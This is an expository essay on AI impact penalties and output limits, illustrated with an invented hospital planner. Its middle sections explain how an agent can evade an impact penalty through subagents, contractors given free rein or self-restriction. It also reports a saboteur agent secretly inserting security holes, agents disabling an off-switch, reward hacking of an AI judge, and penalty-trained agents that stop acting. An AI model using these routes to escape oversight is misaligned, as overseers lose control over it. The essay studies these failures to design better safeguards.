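This doesn't show that random goals are a better measure than reachability, because the version of relative reachability in this test penalized only losses and used the baseline that leads to offsetting. Turner and colleagues expected relative reachability to pass every part of the test if it used their design choices. In later tests by Krakovna and colleagues, both measures avoided interference and offsetting when they used the step-by-step baseline.

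The grids also showed how an agent can become too cautious. Reaching the goal ended the episode, after which the agent could achieve none of its auxiliary goals. The impact was therefore 1, and the agent earned 1 − λ for finishing the task, so it never finished when the weight λ was above 1.

*SafeLife*, a game in which patterns of cells grow, move and die across a large grid, was a harder test. In *SafeLife 1.0* (2019), agents trained without a penalty played well but caused large side effects. In *Avoiding Side Effects in Complex Environments* (2020), Turner, Ratzlaff and Tadepalli then tested AUP on four SafeLife tasks, using a single auxiliary goal that a neural network had derived from random exploration. They measured side effects by the damage to green patterns unrelated to the task.

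| Task | Side effects, compared with no penalty | Reward, compared with no penalty |
|---|---|---|
| Building, few green patterns | 28% | Higher |
| Building, many green patterns | 63% | Lower |
| Building, with cells that appear at random | 39% | 111% |
| Removing red cells | About 75% | Similar |

One goal reduced the damage in every task, though the amount varied. A cruder penalty, which roughly counted the cells that differed from the starting grid, prevented more damage in two of the tasks where nothing changed by itself. In the task with random growth, the agent under this penalty wandered and usually earned nothing, as expected when the baseline is the starting state. Raising AUP's weight far enough made the AUP agent stop moving too.

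Naiff and Goel (2023) reviewed this work three years later in *Low-impact agency* and still found low impact hard to formalize. It was also unclear how to calculate auxiliary values for a language model or how to choose λ.

### A penalty from weaker models' scores

Overman and Bayati (2026), in *Calibrating Conservatism for Scalable Oversight*, address both problems with a method they call Calibrated Collective Oversight. They replace the auxiliary values with scores from a panel of overseers, which can be weaker AI models. A capable agent proposes several actions, one of which is a cautious baseline *a*₀. The system chooses the action with the highest value of

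*U*(*a*) − λ Σ|*q*ᵢ(*a*) − *q*ᵢ(*a*₀)|,

where *U* is the agent's own rating of the action and *q*ᵢ is the score from overseer *i*. The overseers don't have to agree on which action is best. An action is expensive if many of them score it very differently from the baseline.

The system sets the weight from experience. The operator chooses a target rate of harm, α, and after each decision the system updates

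λ_new = λ + η(loss − α),

where the loss is 1 if the action was harmful and 0 if not, and η is the step size. With a target of 5% and a step size of 0.3, one harmful action raises λ by 0.285 and one safe action lowers it by 0.015. It takes 19 safe actions to cancel one harmful action, so λ stays level only when one action in 20 is harmful.

Overman and Bayati tried this on 300 real software bugs from the SWE-bench Lite benchmark. For each bug, Claude Sonnet 4.6 wrote a quick patch, a moderate one and a thorough one. The quick patch was the baseline. About half of the thorough patches came from an agent with secret instructions to add a security hole suited to that code. A weaker model, Claude Haiku 4.5, scored each patch in ten separate calls after reading it alongside four random files from the same project.

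| Selection | Bugs fixed | Harmful patches |
|---|---|---|
| Always the quick patch | 12.0% | 0% |
| 5% target | 14.3% | 5.0% |
| 10% target | 15.3% | 9.7% |
| 25% target | 19.7% | 21.0% |
| Always the thorough patch | 29.0% | 55.0% |

The weaker models kept a stronger agent close to the chosen target, even without information about what kinds of security hole to look for. In a separate test, the rate of sabotage jumped from 20% to 80% partway through. The method stayed within about two percentage points of its target, while an adaptive majority vote went well over.

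With the 5% target, the system fixed seven more bugs out of 300 than it would have by always taking the quick patch, but it let through 15 patches with security holes. Hardly any company would accept that trade. The test was deliberately harsh, however, and the results were better in a text adventure game with no saboteur. There, a 15% target reduced the agent's rate of ethical violations from 21.5% to 12.7% without lowering its reward.

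### What a target rate guarantees

Overman and Bayati prove that after *T* decisions the average loss is at most

α + ((λ_safe − λ₀)/η + 1) / *T*,

where λ₀ is the starting weight and λ_safe is a weight at which the baseline always wins. If λ_safe were 3 and the weight started at 0, the bound for 300 decisions with a 5% target and a step size of 0.3 would be 8.7%. The bound holds even if an adversary picks the tasks. It assumes that the baseline is harmless, that the system learns after each decision whether it did harm, and that at least one overseer scores every other action differently from the baseline.

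The last assumption would be less likely to hold for stronger agents. If an agent hid its security holes so well that the overseers gave harmful patches almost the same scores as the baseline, λ would have to rise until even tiny differences in score ruled out a patch. The system would then choose the baseline most of the time, which would keep the rate of harm near the target but lose most of the useful output. If all the overseers gave a harmful patch exactly the baseline's scores, no value of λ could exclude it.

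The target is also a long-run average. With a 5% target, a hospital that makes one decision a month could make about one harmful decision every 20 months, however bad that decision was. No action can count for more than one unit of loss, so the system treats a catastrophe as a single failure and becomes more cautious only afterwards. Overman and Bayati say that the method isn't well suited to extremely rare catastrophes and should work alongside monitoring of individual actions.

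The guarantee weakens further when harm is discovered late. If the system learns of harm up to *D* decisions late, the bound after *T* decisions grows by *D*/*T*. For a hospital that makes one decision a month and discovers harm a year later, the bound after two years is higher by 12/24, or 50 percentage points. The method suits code review much better, because reviewers may find a security hole within days.

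A penalty could also be based on a direct estimate of an agent's empowerment, which is how much influence it has over what happens next. In *Estimating the Empowerment of Language Model Agents*, Song, Gore and Kleiman-Weiner (2026) built the first estimator that works from an agent's text. In simple games where they could calculate the true value, their estimates correlated with it at 0.80 to 0.94. They designed the estimator to evaluate agents, not to restrain them. A penalty based on empowerment would also miss some side effects, as Krakovna and colleagues had pointed out, because an agent that replaced the sushi on the belt with a vase could have as much influence as before.

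### Training on a penalty alone

Overman and Bayati apply their penalty when the system chooses among proposals. Developers can also train an agent on a penalty, but this can teach it to do nothing. Li and Shi (July 2026) studied this problem in *RLVP*. They were interested in agents that make phone calls for people, but controlled experiments on live calls were impractical, so they used substitutes such as system-administration, customer-service and software-repair tasks. A fixed program deducts points for specific bad actions, such as deleting files or repeating a request that someone has just refused. When they trained agents on the penalty alone, task success fell to zero in every run because agents could avoid the penalty by taking no actions, a problem they call the inaction trap.

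The penalty worked when combined with a reward for success at the task. On a benchmark of command-line tasks, a small language model trained this way averaged 0.66 violations per task, compared with 3.71 after training on success alone. It also took about three times as many productive actions. Success rates were 9.7% and 12.2% respectively, a difference within the noise. Since the model rarely succeeded under either method, it is unclear how much the penalty would lower a capable agent's success rate.

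Li and Shi recommend penalizing specific actions and never a lack of progress, since the easiest way to avoid unproductive steps is to take none. They also give credit for the correct alternative and show the agent a few examples of it. In one task, the agent had to request access before writing to a protected file, or the write would fail silently. Agents trained only on rewards never learned to request access, but a single demonstration was enough to teach it.

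Penalties for listed actions are narrower than a general measure of impact, and somebody has to write the list. But the inaction trap applies to both. Doing nothing has zero impact by definition when it is the baseline.

### Whether a penalty can ignore human values

AUP is appealing largely because it might work without anyone specifying what people value. The post that introduced it, *Towards a New Impact Measure*, expresses the hope that AUP could make unaligned agents of any intelligence do small bad things instead of big ones. If a penalty needed a full description of human values, designers could give the AI that description as its goal and skip the penalty.

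*Reversible changes* (Armstrong, 2019) argues that no useful measure of side effects can be completely neutral about values. Suppose a robot can save time by running through a shallow pool, but will kick a bucket of water into the pool on the way. If people just want a bucket of water, anyone can refill it. If a factory needs the water's exact balance of salts, replacing it takes a lot of work. If the water is from the last bath of somebody's late husband, nobody can replace it. The physical event is the same in all three cases, but whether it can be undone depends on what people value about the water. Making the robot always avoid the bucket doesn't solve the problem, because almost every action causes a large, permanent loss by the standards of some possible goal, and a robot that avoided all such losses would never move.

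Michael Cohen, who worked on BoMAI, replied that AUP could distinguish some of these cases. Spilling the water would reduce the value of every goal that needs the salts by roughly the cost of mixing them again, so the penalty would be higher for an expensive mixture. That seems right for the factory's water, but not for the bath water, whose value to the widow doesn't depend on its usefulness for other goals.

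Turner thought Armstrong had misunderstood the purpose of AUP, which is to stop an agent from taking power away from people, not to work out which objects they treasure. Victoria Krakovna accepted that a neutral measure couldn't tell a treasured bucket from an ordinary one, but didn't think an impact measure had to be neutral, as long as it needed less information about human values than a full description of them would. Armstrong agreed, and pointed out that people with very different values can still agree on what counts as a low impact.

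Other critics doubt that even this compromise will work. In the discussion *best reasons for pessimism about impact of impact measures*, one contributor quotes Rohin Shah's view that it is hard for a measure to be independent of human values, prevent every catastrophe and leave the AI useful, all at once. Krakovna's own main worry was that random goals would mostly concern things like the positions of air molecules. She also worried about unpredictable effects, since taking a different route to work can change who is later born. If the penalty ignores such effects, an agent might cause them on purpose, and if it includes them, no action has a low impact.

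Another contributor objected that AUP aims only to prevent catastrophes, so people couldn't safely use it for ordinary work, such as designing a better product, where smaller harms matter too. This objection applies to the hospital, because losing a patient's place in the queue is far from a catastrophe but is the sort of harm the managers want to avoid.

### Penalizing the hospital's plans

AUP measures what an agent could achieve, but a planner doesn't act, so the managers would measure what the hospital could achieve in the year after the plan ends. In an invented example, they choose three abilities and give each a value of 100 under the ordinary timetable. The plan's impact is the total change in these values divided by 300.

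| Plan | Names removed | Emergency surgery | Follow-up care | Surgery for everyone now on the list | Impact |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary timetable | 0 | 100 | 100 | 100 | 0 |
| Saturday sessions | 1,200 | 95 | 95 | 110 | 0.07 |
| Ten-day letter | 1,500 | 100 | 100 | 60 | 0.13 |
| Deferred care and maintenance | 1,560 | 80 | 55 | 85 | 0.27 |

The planner defers care when the weight is below 450, sends the letter between 450 and 4,500, runs the Saturday sessions between 4,500 and 18,000, and changes nothing above 18,000.

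Unlike a list of forbidden harms, the penalty covers broken scanners even if the managers never thought of them, because a broken scanner reduces the hospital's ability to do emergency surgery. But the model that predicts the hospital's abilities has to include wear on the equipment, or deferring care will look better than it is.

The result also depends heavily on which abilities the managers choose. If they leave out surgery for people now on the list, the letter's measured impact is zero. It then beats the Saturday sessions at every weight and is the best plan at any weight above about 185. Penalizing effects on the hospital's capacity but not on its patients would therefore favor removing patients from the list. The managers can prevent this by specifying just one more ability. This supports Krakovna's position that a penalty can work with partial information about values, although the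 managers must choose the right abilities to include.

Penalizing gains causes a different problem. A plan to train nurses might raise all three abilities to 130, giving it an impact of 0.3, which is a higher penalty than deferring care receives. The managers could count only losses, but then a plan that gave the planner control of a neighbouring hospital's operating theatres would also receive no penalty. Counting only losses is probably the better choice for a weak planner that only advises on schedules, but a strong planner might use the extra control or build a subagent to use it.

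The managers wouldn't know these thresholds in advance. They could start with a very high weight and lower it until the planner recommends something other than the ordinary timetable, which would be the Saturday sessions. Armstrong and Levinstein warn that this procedure may not be safe. The range of weights that gives useful and harmless plans could be very narrow, so after a million reductions with no effect, the next could skip that range and produce a dangerous plan.

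## How a planner can get around an impact penalty

Choosing the right weight helps only if harmful plans have a high measured impact. A strong search might find a harmful plan whose measured impact is zero, which no weight would rule out. Stuart Armstrong's *Subagents and impact measures, full and fully illustrated* (2020) explains how this could happen. Attainable utility preservation (AUP) measures what the agent itself could achieve. An agent can therefore keep its penalty low by handing the work to a subagent, a second system that it builds or activates to act on its behalf. It can also do so by giving up some of its own future options.

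### The red button and the blue button

Armstrong worked through his argument by hand on a small grid, without training any agents. A robot earns its reward when any robot first steps on a blue button. The penalty uses one auxiliary goal, getting a robot onto a red button, as a stand-in for gaining power. If the robot is *n* moves from the red button, the most it can achieve on that goal is γ<sup>*n*</sup>, where γ is the discount factor.

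Under the stepwise inaction baseline, which compares each action with pausing for one step, the robot can avoid the penalty completely. It builds a second robot, the subagent, from nearby parts but leaves off the legs. The quickest way to get a robot onto the red button is still for the first robot to walk there itself, so its ability hasn't changed and the penalty is zero. It then programs the subagent to do nothing for two turns and act freely after that. Attaching the legs adds no penalty either, because the subagent will be idle for those two turns and can't interfere if the first robot heads straight for the red button. From then on the first robot does nothing, which matches the baseline exactly, so the penalty stays at zero whatever the subagent does.

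The two-turn delay is one case of a more general trick. The robot programs the subagent so that, if the robot ever pursues an auxiliary goal, the subagent will help or hinder it just enough to keep the robot's measured abilities the same. The robot never pursues one, so the subagent is free to act.

Armstrong's first example, in *Appendix*, shows how much power a planner can hide from the penalty by building a subagent. A robot has to walk down a long corridor lined with devices that would let it teleport anywhere. At first the penalty works, and the robot zigzags to stay exactly two moves from the nearest device. But if walking would take at least three turns longer than building a subagent, the robot builds one, and the subagent gains the power to teleport.

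### Comparing with inaction from the start

The designers could instead compare the world with what it would be if the robot had never acted. Nothing in the grid moves by itself, so this baseline is always the starting position, eight moves from the red button. A short corridor to the blue button passes right beside the red one, while a long, winding corridor never comes closer than eight moves. Suppose that γ is 0.9 and that the penalty counts only gains in ability:

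| Who stands next to the red button | Most the robot could achieve on the red goal | Penalty at that moment |
|---|---|---|
| Nobody | 0.43 | 0 |
| The robot | 0.90 | 0.47 |
| A subagent that obeys the robot | 0.90 | 0.47 |
| A subagent that ignores the robot | 0.43 | 0 |

On its own, the robot takes the long corridor. With an independent subagent, it can take the short one, because the formula measures only what the robot itself could do. This works only if the robot gives up control of the subagent. If the subagent would obey a shout of "go south!", its position would count as part of the robot's own power.

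The penalty still partly restricts the subagent. If the short corridor ran across the red button, the robot could achieve the red goal just by waiting for the subagent to get there, so the penalty would rise. The subagent therefore can't press the red button, but it can get into a position to press it, so the penalty now limits only one use of power rather than power itself.

A penalty for losing abilities is harder to get around. Suppose the robot has the only pair of legs. If it gives them to an independent subagent, it can no longer reach the red button and is penalized for the loss. It could give them to a subagent that obeys orders, but then it still has the ability that the penalty was meant to preserve.

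AUP counts both gains and losses, so the robot needs a subagent that obeys, but slowly enough that the robot gains no advantage from it. With many auxiliary goals, the subagent would have to satisfy many such conditions at once. Armstrong thought a capable agent could probably manage this, partly because the penalty only has to be lower than the penalty for doing the job directly.

| Measure | What it limits | Against pausing at each step | Against inaction from the start |
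|---|---|---|---|
| AUP | Gaining or losing power | Fails | Mostly fails |
| Relative reachability | Losing options | Fails | Holds |
| Armstrong and Levinstein's many variables | Changing the world | Fails | Holds |

The many-variables measure still works in the last column because it counts a change no matter who causes it. Relative reachability still works because it requires the agent to keep its options open, and a subagent doesn't help the agent avoid that requirement. But an agent can keep its options open and still become powerful, and limiting its power is what matters most for a very capable system.

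These results favor the baseline of inaction from the start, although it can encourage an agent to undo its own good work. *Tradeoff between desirable properties for baseline choices in impact measures* (Victoria Krakovna, posting as Vika, 2020) gives a separate reason to prefer it. In its example, an agent accelerates a car toward a red light with a pedestrian crossing beyond it. The stepwise baseline penalizes the acceleration because it would lead to a collision. Once the car is moving, though, hitting the pedestrian is the default outcome, so the stepwise baseline adds no penalty for driving on and may penalize braking. Inaction from the start compares each outcome with a car that never set off, which makes braking clearly better.

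Vika suggests preventing the undoing by giving the agent the task reward for as long as the task stays done. The hospital could score its waiting list every month instead of once. A planner that cancelled ordinary sessions after the first count would then lose points.

### Why the penalty can't just include subagents

The designers might try adding the subagent's abilities to the robot's. They would then need to define a subagent, which Armstrong points out might be just a boulder that the robot sets rolling toward the blue button. It makes no sense to ask what a boulder could achieve if it tried, because it can't decide to turn south, but a subagent with a fixed program can't turn south either.

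A commenter considered a version that would penalize any rise in how well the auxiliary goals could be achieved, whoever was responsible. The agent would then have a reason to stop people from getting too good at those goals, because the penalty would apply to subagents and people alike. Another comment gave the example of a couple whose son breaks a vase. Their responsibility depends on his age and much else, and the commenter expected a robust impact measure to need similar detail about its surroundings. Turner disagreed, saying he thought responsibility was a distraction and that simple measures had already worked in complex environments.

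### Giving up options nobody wanted

The robot can exploit this loophole without a subagent. *Dynamic inconsistency of the inaction and initial state baseline* describes a robot that can reach a blue button in eight moves by passing within three squares of a red one, or in 46 moves by staying at least seven squares away. Suppose the robot can first block itself from moving south, toward the red button, for long enough to finish. It incurs one penalty for losing that ability, then takes the short route with no further penalty, because walking past the red button no longer makes that button easier to reach.

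Armstrong calls this time-inconsistency, which means that an agent would accept a loss now to restrict its own later choices. Odysseus had himself tied to the mast for a similar reason, but he expected to want to steer toward the sirens. The robot would not have gone south anyway, so giving up that option changes only its score.

*Dynamic inconsistency of the inaction and initial state baseline* shows that the same problem occurs with fixed baselines, so it can't be due only to the stepwise baseline resetting at every step. Armstrong's follow-up, *Why is the impact penalty time-inconsistent?*, argues that the problem arises because the penalty depends on the best the agent could do with its available actions, so removing an action changes the penalty. A penalty that depended only on the state of the world would give the agent no reason to remove actions. But the distinction isn't sharp, since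 "the robot can't turn south" can also be written as a fact about the world, such as a jammed wheel.

One commenter suggested having a system outside the agent calculate the penalty as if the agent had never restricted itself. This would work only if the outside system ignored the agent's promises. If it treated a promise never to take a high-impact action as binding, it would leave those actions out of the calculation, and the penalty would disappear.

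### Turner's replies

Turner called this problem the main open challenge in impact measurement when Armstrong first described it. He soon proposed changes to AUP for highly capable agents. The most important was to drop the auxiliary goals and penalize the agent for becoming better able to achieve its own goal. Agents seek power because it helps with their goals, he argued, and an agent can't become better at its own goal while a measure of exactly that ability stays the same. His final version of the penalty was

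λ × max(*V*(after *a*) − *V*(after ∅), 0) / (*V*(now) − *Q*(now, ∅)).

*V* is the most the agent could still achieve on its task from a given situation, and *Q*(now, ∅) is the most it could achieve if it paused for one step first. The top of the fraction is the ability that action *a* adds compared with pausing, and the bottom is how much the agent would lose by pausing. The penalty no longer counts immediate reward or lost ability. Turner tested the formula on the off-switch grid. An agent with the original AUP penalty disabled the switch at weights of up to 1, but with the new formula it did so only at weights of up to 0.125.

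Armstrong replied that a subagent could still let the robot avoid the penalty. Suppose the robot needs *N* turns to build one. The robot programs the subagent to hold it back for one turn if the subagent is finished on time, and to start work at once if the subagent is finished a turn late. Building and pausing then leave the robot equally able to achieve its goal at every step, so the numerator of the fraction is always zero. Once the subagent exists, the robot does nothing and incurs no penalty.

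Turner accepted the general point that an agent can undermine AUP if it can restrict its own future actions. He thought it somewhat more likely than not that the problem had no clean solution, and said that his formula was not safe for a highly capable AI. But he noted that people had declared AUP doomed many times, and each time the flaw had turned out to be a fixable design choice. Armstrong answered that people had also announced many successful impact measures, and someone had found a way to break each one. He conceded that he was surprised half of AUP was intact, since he hadn't expected its limits on losing power to survive.

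Rohin Shah also criticized the new version, doubting that "achieve the goal without becoming more able to achieve it" had a clear meaning. Turner's example was a factory manager who must make paperclips without expanding capacity. Shah asked whether the manager could repair a broken machine, buy better steel or make the staff work longer hours.

Krakovna imagined an AI that designs viruses in a laboratory and carelessly lets one escape. A pandemic wouldn't make it better at designing viruses, so the penalty would discourage it from reading biology textbooks but not from causing the pandemic. I think this is the most damaging objection, because it doesn't require an agent clever enough to build a subagent. AUP with well-chosen auxiliary goals could at least register the harm.

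### Whether impact measures would help at all

Some researchers doubted that impact penalties would help even before Armstrong found the loophole. Turner collected their reasons in 2019 in *best reasons for pessimism about impact of impact measures*, after a colleague wrote that such work was very unlikely to make much progress on the core problems of alignment. One contributor argued that dividing a problem helps only if the parts don't depend on each other, and that designers using a penalty still face the original problem because they must correctly specify both the goal and what to penalize. Daniel Filan suspected that a workable measure would have to describe the world much as people do, in which case designers might as well teach the AI human values directly.

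Krakovna thought that partial information about human values could be enough, and pointed to a method that inferred what amounts to an impact measure only from how people had arranged their surroundings before the AI arrived. For example, an intact vase in the middle of a busy room suggests that people have taken care not to break it.

Others saw more modest uses for impact measures. *four ways an impact measure could help alignment* includes using one as a safeguard when a goal is roughly right but may contain mistakes, since it discourages extreme ways of achieving the goal. *Impact measurement and value-neutrality verification* expects impact measures to help little in giving an AI the right goals, but suggests that understanding impact better could help people check whether an AI's planning machinery favors some goals over others.

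Shah considered the original AUP a good stand-in for power, one that fails only in strange circumstances or when something is searching for its flaws. That seems about right for planners. AUP could give real protection to a hospital with a weak planner, but a strong planner is more likely to find the flaws, even if nobody designed it to look for them.

### A contractor with a free hand

Although a written plan can't build a robot, it can include hiring someone. Suppose a plan calls for the hospital to give an outside firm a twelve-month contract to manage the waiting list. The contract pays the firm for each name it removes and gives the managers no say in its methods. The firm also promises to restore every name if the hospital ever decides to operate on everyone now on the list. On paper, the hospital could still provide emergency surgery, follow-up care and surgery for those patients exactly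 as before, so the measured impact is zero.

The managers see the list getting shorter and never invoke the promise. Meanwhile, the firm sends the ten-day letter and removes 1,500 names. With the figures from the earlier comparison, this contract beats the Saturday sessions at every weight, and it beats every other plan at any weight above 225. The planner only needs a vocabulary that includes an open-ended step, such as hiring a contractor.

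The managers can close much of this gap by also penalizing the effects they expect, whoever causes them. For instance, they could count every patient who leaves the list without surgery or a confirmed reason. This is closer to the many-variables measure, which still works when a planner acts through subagents. However, the managers would have to predict what the firm will do, which is difficult when it can choose its own methods. It is safest to assume that the firm will do whatever shortens the list fastest within the terms of its contract.

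Escaping a limit on power usually means giving up control, so Armstrong's analysis also suggests that a reviewer should check for any step after which the managers can't stop or redirect the person doing the work, or can do so only slowly. The reviewer should also be suspicious of promises that lower the measured impact by ruling out something nobody would have done, or that apply only in circumstances the plan makes unlikely. To test whether the low score depends on those promises, the reviewer can delete them and see whether the calculated impact rises sharply. How much a contract lets a firm decide is a better warning sign than the mere presence of a contractor, since hospitals routinely outsource cleaning and laundry.

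Nobody appears to have published a test of this loophole in language-model systems in 2025 or 2026. The closest work is Overman and Bayati's experiment, in which weaker models compared a stronger agent's patches with a cautious baseline. The security holes in that experiment were in the code that the weaker models read, whereas a plan that delegates leaves the harmful part for someone else to write later. A simple test would give a planner the same tasks with and without a hiring step and measure whether raising the penalty makes it hire more often.

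## Choosing, combining and testing constraints for a given task

Someone who needs help from an AI they don't fully trust should ask for the least open-ended output that meets their need. A choice from a list may be enough. If it isn't, a longer answer that a machine can check may be. They should ask for a plan only if neither is enough, and should then fix the plan's vocabulary, length and scoring, in that order, before adding an impact penalty.

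### Reasons for the order

A list of allowed outputs comes first because people can vet every item on it, and a stronger search can't add any. Machine-checked answers come next. They can be much longer, and a sound checker still rejects false ones, but people must be able to specify exactly what they want. For most plans, people can't do that, and they can't vet every possible output either.

The vocabulary comes before the length because a ten-step limit restricts little if one step can be "run this program". The length comes before the scoring because managers have to know how much a proposal covers before they can forecast its effects. A month of theatre sessions is much easier to judge than a year's reorganization.

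The impact penalty comes last because the right weight depends on which plans remain and how they score. In the earlier comparison of the hospital's plans, the Saturday sessions won only at weights between 4,500 and 18,000. If the vocabulary excludes the ten-day letter, they win at weights between 1,800 and 18,000. If the score also counts the 900 follow-up appointments that deferring care would leave overdue, they win at any weight below 18,000. The managers can then get a good plan even if they misjudge the weight badly. Overman and Bayati similarly adjust only the weight, after someone has chosen the overseers and the cautious baseline.

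The managers may still have to return to the previous step. For example, if the planner recommends the ordinary timetable at every useful weight, the vocabulary may be too small.

### The hospital from start to finish

In this invented example, hospital staff write 32 plans for cutting the waiting list from 4,000 names to 2,800, and a low-bandwidth oracle picks the best one. That plan would remove 900 names by operating on Saturdays, which is 300 short of the target. If 3,100 names were acceptable, the managers should stop here.

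The managers next consider asking for an answer that a program can check. The program could check the staffing of a rota but not how a plan treats patients, so they keep it for checking rotas and ask for a plan.

The planner generates 10,000 candidates. The best useful one would remove 1,700 names, but 400 harmful ones score higher. The managers then add one limit at a time:

| Limit added | A harmful plan it stops | A useful plan it stops | Harmful plans that still beat the best useful one | Names the best useful plan removes |
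|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | | | 400 | 1,700 |
| Vocabulary of 20 step types | Send the ten-day letter | Borrow another hospital's theatres | 60 | 1,500 |
| One month and 40 steps at a time | Drain staff from follow-up clinics through hundreds of rota changes | Reorganize every surgeon's week at once | 25 | 1,350 |
| Score includes overdue follow-ups and the managers' forecasts | Postpone follow-up clinics | Open a day-surgery unit whose benefits the managers underestimate | 6 | 1,250 |
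| Impact penalty | Fill the emergency theatre with planned operations | Train nurses, which raises all the hospital's abilities | 1 | 1,200 |

The vocabulary provides most of the protection because it has no step for writing freely to patients or hiring a firm to manage the list. The monthly limit helps only if the managers compare each proposal with the original timetable.

The best useful plan that remains is also to operate on Saturdays. The planner does better than the staff because it finds enough people for 25 sessions a month instead of about 19. With the limits, the planner removes 500 fewer names than the best useful plan would have without them, but still 300 more than the oracle's choice. Whether those 300 names justify using a planner at all depends on the harmful plan that is left.

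That plan fills the sessions with patients who need simple operations. More staff are qualified to do these, so the hospital can run more sessions and remove 1,300 names. Meanwhile, patients who need complicated surgery wait longer and get sicker. Every step is in the vocabulary, each month's plan is short, follow-up care happens on time, and the abilities covered by the impact penalty hardly change.

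### When several filters miss the same hazard

All four limits miss this plan because they all treat the patients on the list as interchangeable. Dung and Mai (2025), in *AI Alignment Strategies from a Risk Perspective*, examine this kind of shared failure across AI safety as a whole. Developers increasingly rely on defense in depth, meaning several protections that would all have to fail before harm occurs. If ten protections each fail 10% of the time and their failures are independent, all ten fail at once only one time in ten billion. If their failures are perfectly correlated, all ten fail at once 10% of the time, so nine of them add nothing.

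Three filters that each miss 10% of hazards would miss 0.1% together if their errors were independent. But suppose that 2% of hazards are of a kind that none of the three can detect, and that the filters' other errors are independent. Each filter still misses 10% when tested alone, but together they miss about 2.1%, or 20 times as many as the managers would expect. With hazards making up 1% of candidates and scoring highest, as in the earlier calculation, the chance of picking one would be:

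| Candidates | Independent errors | 2% of hazards invisible to all three | Identical errors |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 1% | 19% | 63% |
| 10,000 | 10% | 87% | over 99.9% |

Each of the three filters misses 10% of hazards on its own, so together they miss at most 10% as long as the mix of hazards stays the same. Training a planner against the filters can change that mix, and the combined miss rate could then rise well above 10%.

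Dung and Mai conclude that a protection that fails in different conditions from the others can be worth more than a more reliable one that fails in the same conditions. In the 2% example, the managers could replace one filter with another that misses 30% of hazards but errs independently of the rest, which would reduce the combined miss rate from 2.1% to 0.8%. At the hospital, such a check might be a surgeon who looks at who is still waiting and how ill they are. The surgeon would overlook plenty of problems in the rota, but would probably notice that nobody was getting complicated surgery.

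Nobody has measured how likely the limits on oracles and planners are to fail together. Dung and Mai compared seven alignment techniques against seven ways of failing, and tentatively found that the techniques shared many of them. Their comparison was theoretical and mostly covered training methods rather than limits on outputs.

### Testing a limit by searching harder

Testers can check whether a limit holds by keeping the question and the limit fixed while raising the number of candidates or the amount of training. At each level, they record the proxy score and a measure of harm or quality that was not used in the selection. *Optimizing the Score, Losing Sight of the Task* (Wahi, 2026) treats a rise in the proxy score alongside a fall in the independent measure as a sign of over-optimization.

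A higher score can be misleading even if the independent measure doesn't fall. Wahi describes a system that identified defects and explained its findings to an AI judge. A revised prompt raised the explanations' pass rate from 23.1% to 80.0% by using the judge's preferred vocabulary, but the system's precision at identifying defects didn't change. Rewriting a planner's instructions until its score improves is therefore also a form of optimization, and testers should check the results in the same way.

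Adding candidates can reveal a fault that ordinary accuracy tests miss. Gui, Shao and colleagues (2026), in *Whether or Where?*, write the average true quality of the best-scoring of *N* answers as

*V*(*N*) = ∫₀¹ *Q*(*u*) *N* *u*^(*N*−1) d*u*,

where *u* is an answer's rank by proxy score, from 0 for the lowest to 1 for the highest, and *Q*(*u*) is the average true quality of answers at that rank. As *N* grows, the factor *N* *u*^(*N*−1) puts nearly all the weight on the highest ranks. With 64 candidates, almost half of the winners come from the top 1% of scores. A scorer can therefore rank most answers well and still make a poor choice, if its few worst errors are at the top.

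How often this happens seems to depend on the task. Gui and colleagues tested 13 learned scorers on five kinds of task, with 32 answers to each question and a reliable way to tell which were correct. In 59 of the 65 combinations of scorer and task, the top-scoring eighth of the answers was no worse than average. The six exceptions all involved writing code. One scorer did best with two candidates and had lost 5.9 percentage points of correctness by 32. Three others did worse than a random choice even with two candidates, and lost between 7.6 and 17.1 points by 32. One of these was the 340-billion-parameter Nemotron, so a large scorer isn't necessarily safe.

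Gui and colleagues then used half of the questions to choose a maximum number of candidates and the other half to check that choice. In the six bad combinations, using the chosen maximum raised correctness by 9.2 points compared with always searching all 32 candidates. The test is easy to run, but it needs questions with known answers, which a hospital mostly lacks.

*Mitigating Reward Hacking in RLHF via Bayesian Non-negative Reward Modeling* (2026) compared three scorers that each picked from up to 405 candidates. The standard scorer gave its own picks the highest scores of the three, but a separate model that stood in for human judgment rated those picks the lowest. *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (2026), a survey, reports that scorers that reason before giving a score did better in validation tests, but this advantage shrank and often reversed when developers trained a system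 against them. Testing a scorer on a fixed set of answers therefore can't replace testing it under optimization.

### How much searching is worthwhile

More searching also brings less benefit when the scorer has learned from little data. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, studied scorers trained on comparisons, each of which records which of two answers is better. In their model, the average true gain is at most

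σ√(2 min{*K*, log(1 + 2*pM*)}).

σ is the spread in the answers' true quality, *M* is the number of comparisons, and *p* is the share of all possible answers that are relevant to a given question. *K* is the optimization pressure, which for the best of *N* candidates is at most log *N* − (*N* − 1)/*N*, using natural logarithms.

Suppose the hospital's managers have compared 10,000 pairs of proposals, and 1% of proposals are relevant to any given month. The second term is then about 5.3, and *K* reaches this at around 550 candidates. Searching more candidates than that can't raise the ceiling on the benefit, but it can still turn up more hazards. The model assumes each answer's true quality is drawn independently from a bell curve, so it doesn't represent rare disasters.

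Aouad and colleagues checked the prediction with scorers of up to 4 billion parameters, trained on up to 300,000 comparisons made by a 70-billion-parameter model. They searched up to 8,192 answers to each question. The best true gain grew roughly with √(log *M*), where *M* is the number of comparisons, although log *M* fitted the smallest scorer almost as well. Under either formula, the gain grows very slowly as comparisons are added.

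The managers could test their own limits by asking surgeons to read the chosen plans without seeing the scores. In another invented example, the surgeons estimate how many patients each plan would harm:

| Candidates | Names removed | Patients harmed |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 950 | 4 |
| 100 | 1,100 | 4 |
| 1,000 | 1,200 | 5 |
| 10,000 | 1,300 | 31 |

The last increase removes 100 more names and harms six times as many patients, because the search has found the plan that favors simple operations. Stopping at 1,000 candidates would not reliably prevent this, because the managers run a new search every month. If one candidate in 5,000 favors simple operations in this way, a search of 1,000 has an 18% chance of finding one, and the chance rises to 91% over twelve searches. The test therefore has to cover at least as many candidates as the planner will generate in a year. The managers should also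 correct the score so that urgent cases count for more.

A good result at 10,000 candidates doesn't show what would happen at a million. Gui and colleagues prove that, with *N* candidates, a fault confined to the top fraction δ of scores can change average quality by at most 1 − (1 − δ)^*N* of its full range. If the fault affects the top 0.01% of scores, this limit is about 1% of the range with 100 candidates and 63% with 10,000. They advise never extrapolating a rising quality curve beyond the number of candidates tested.

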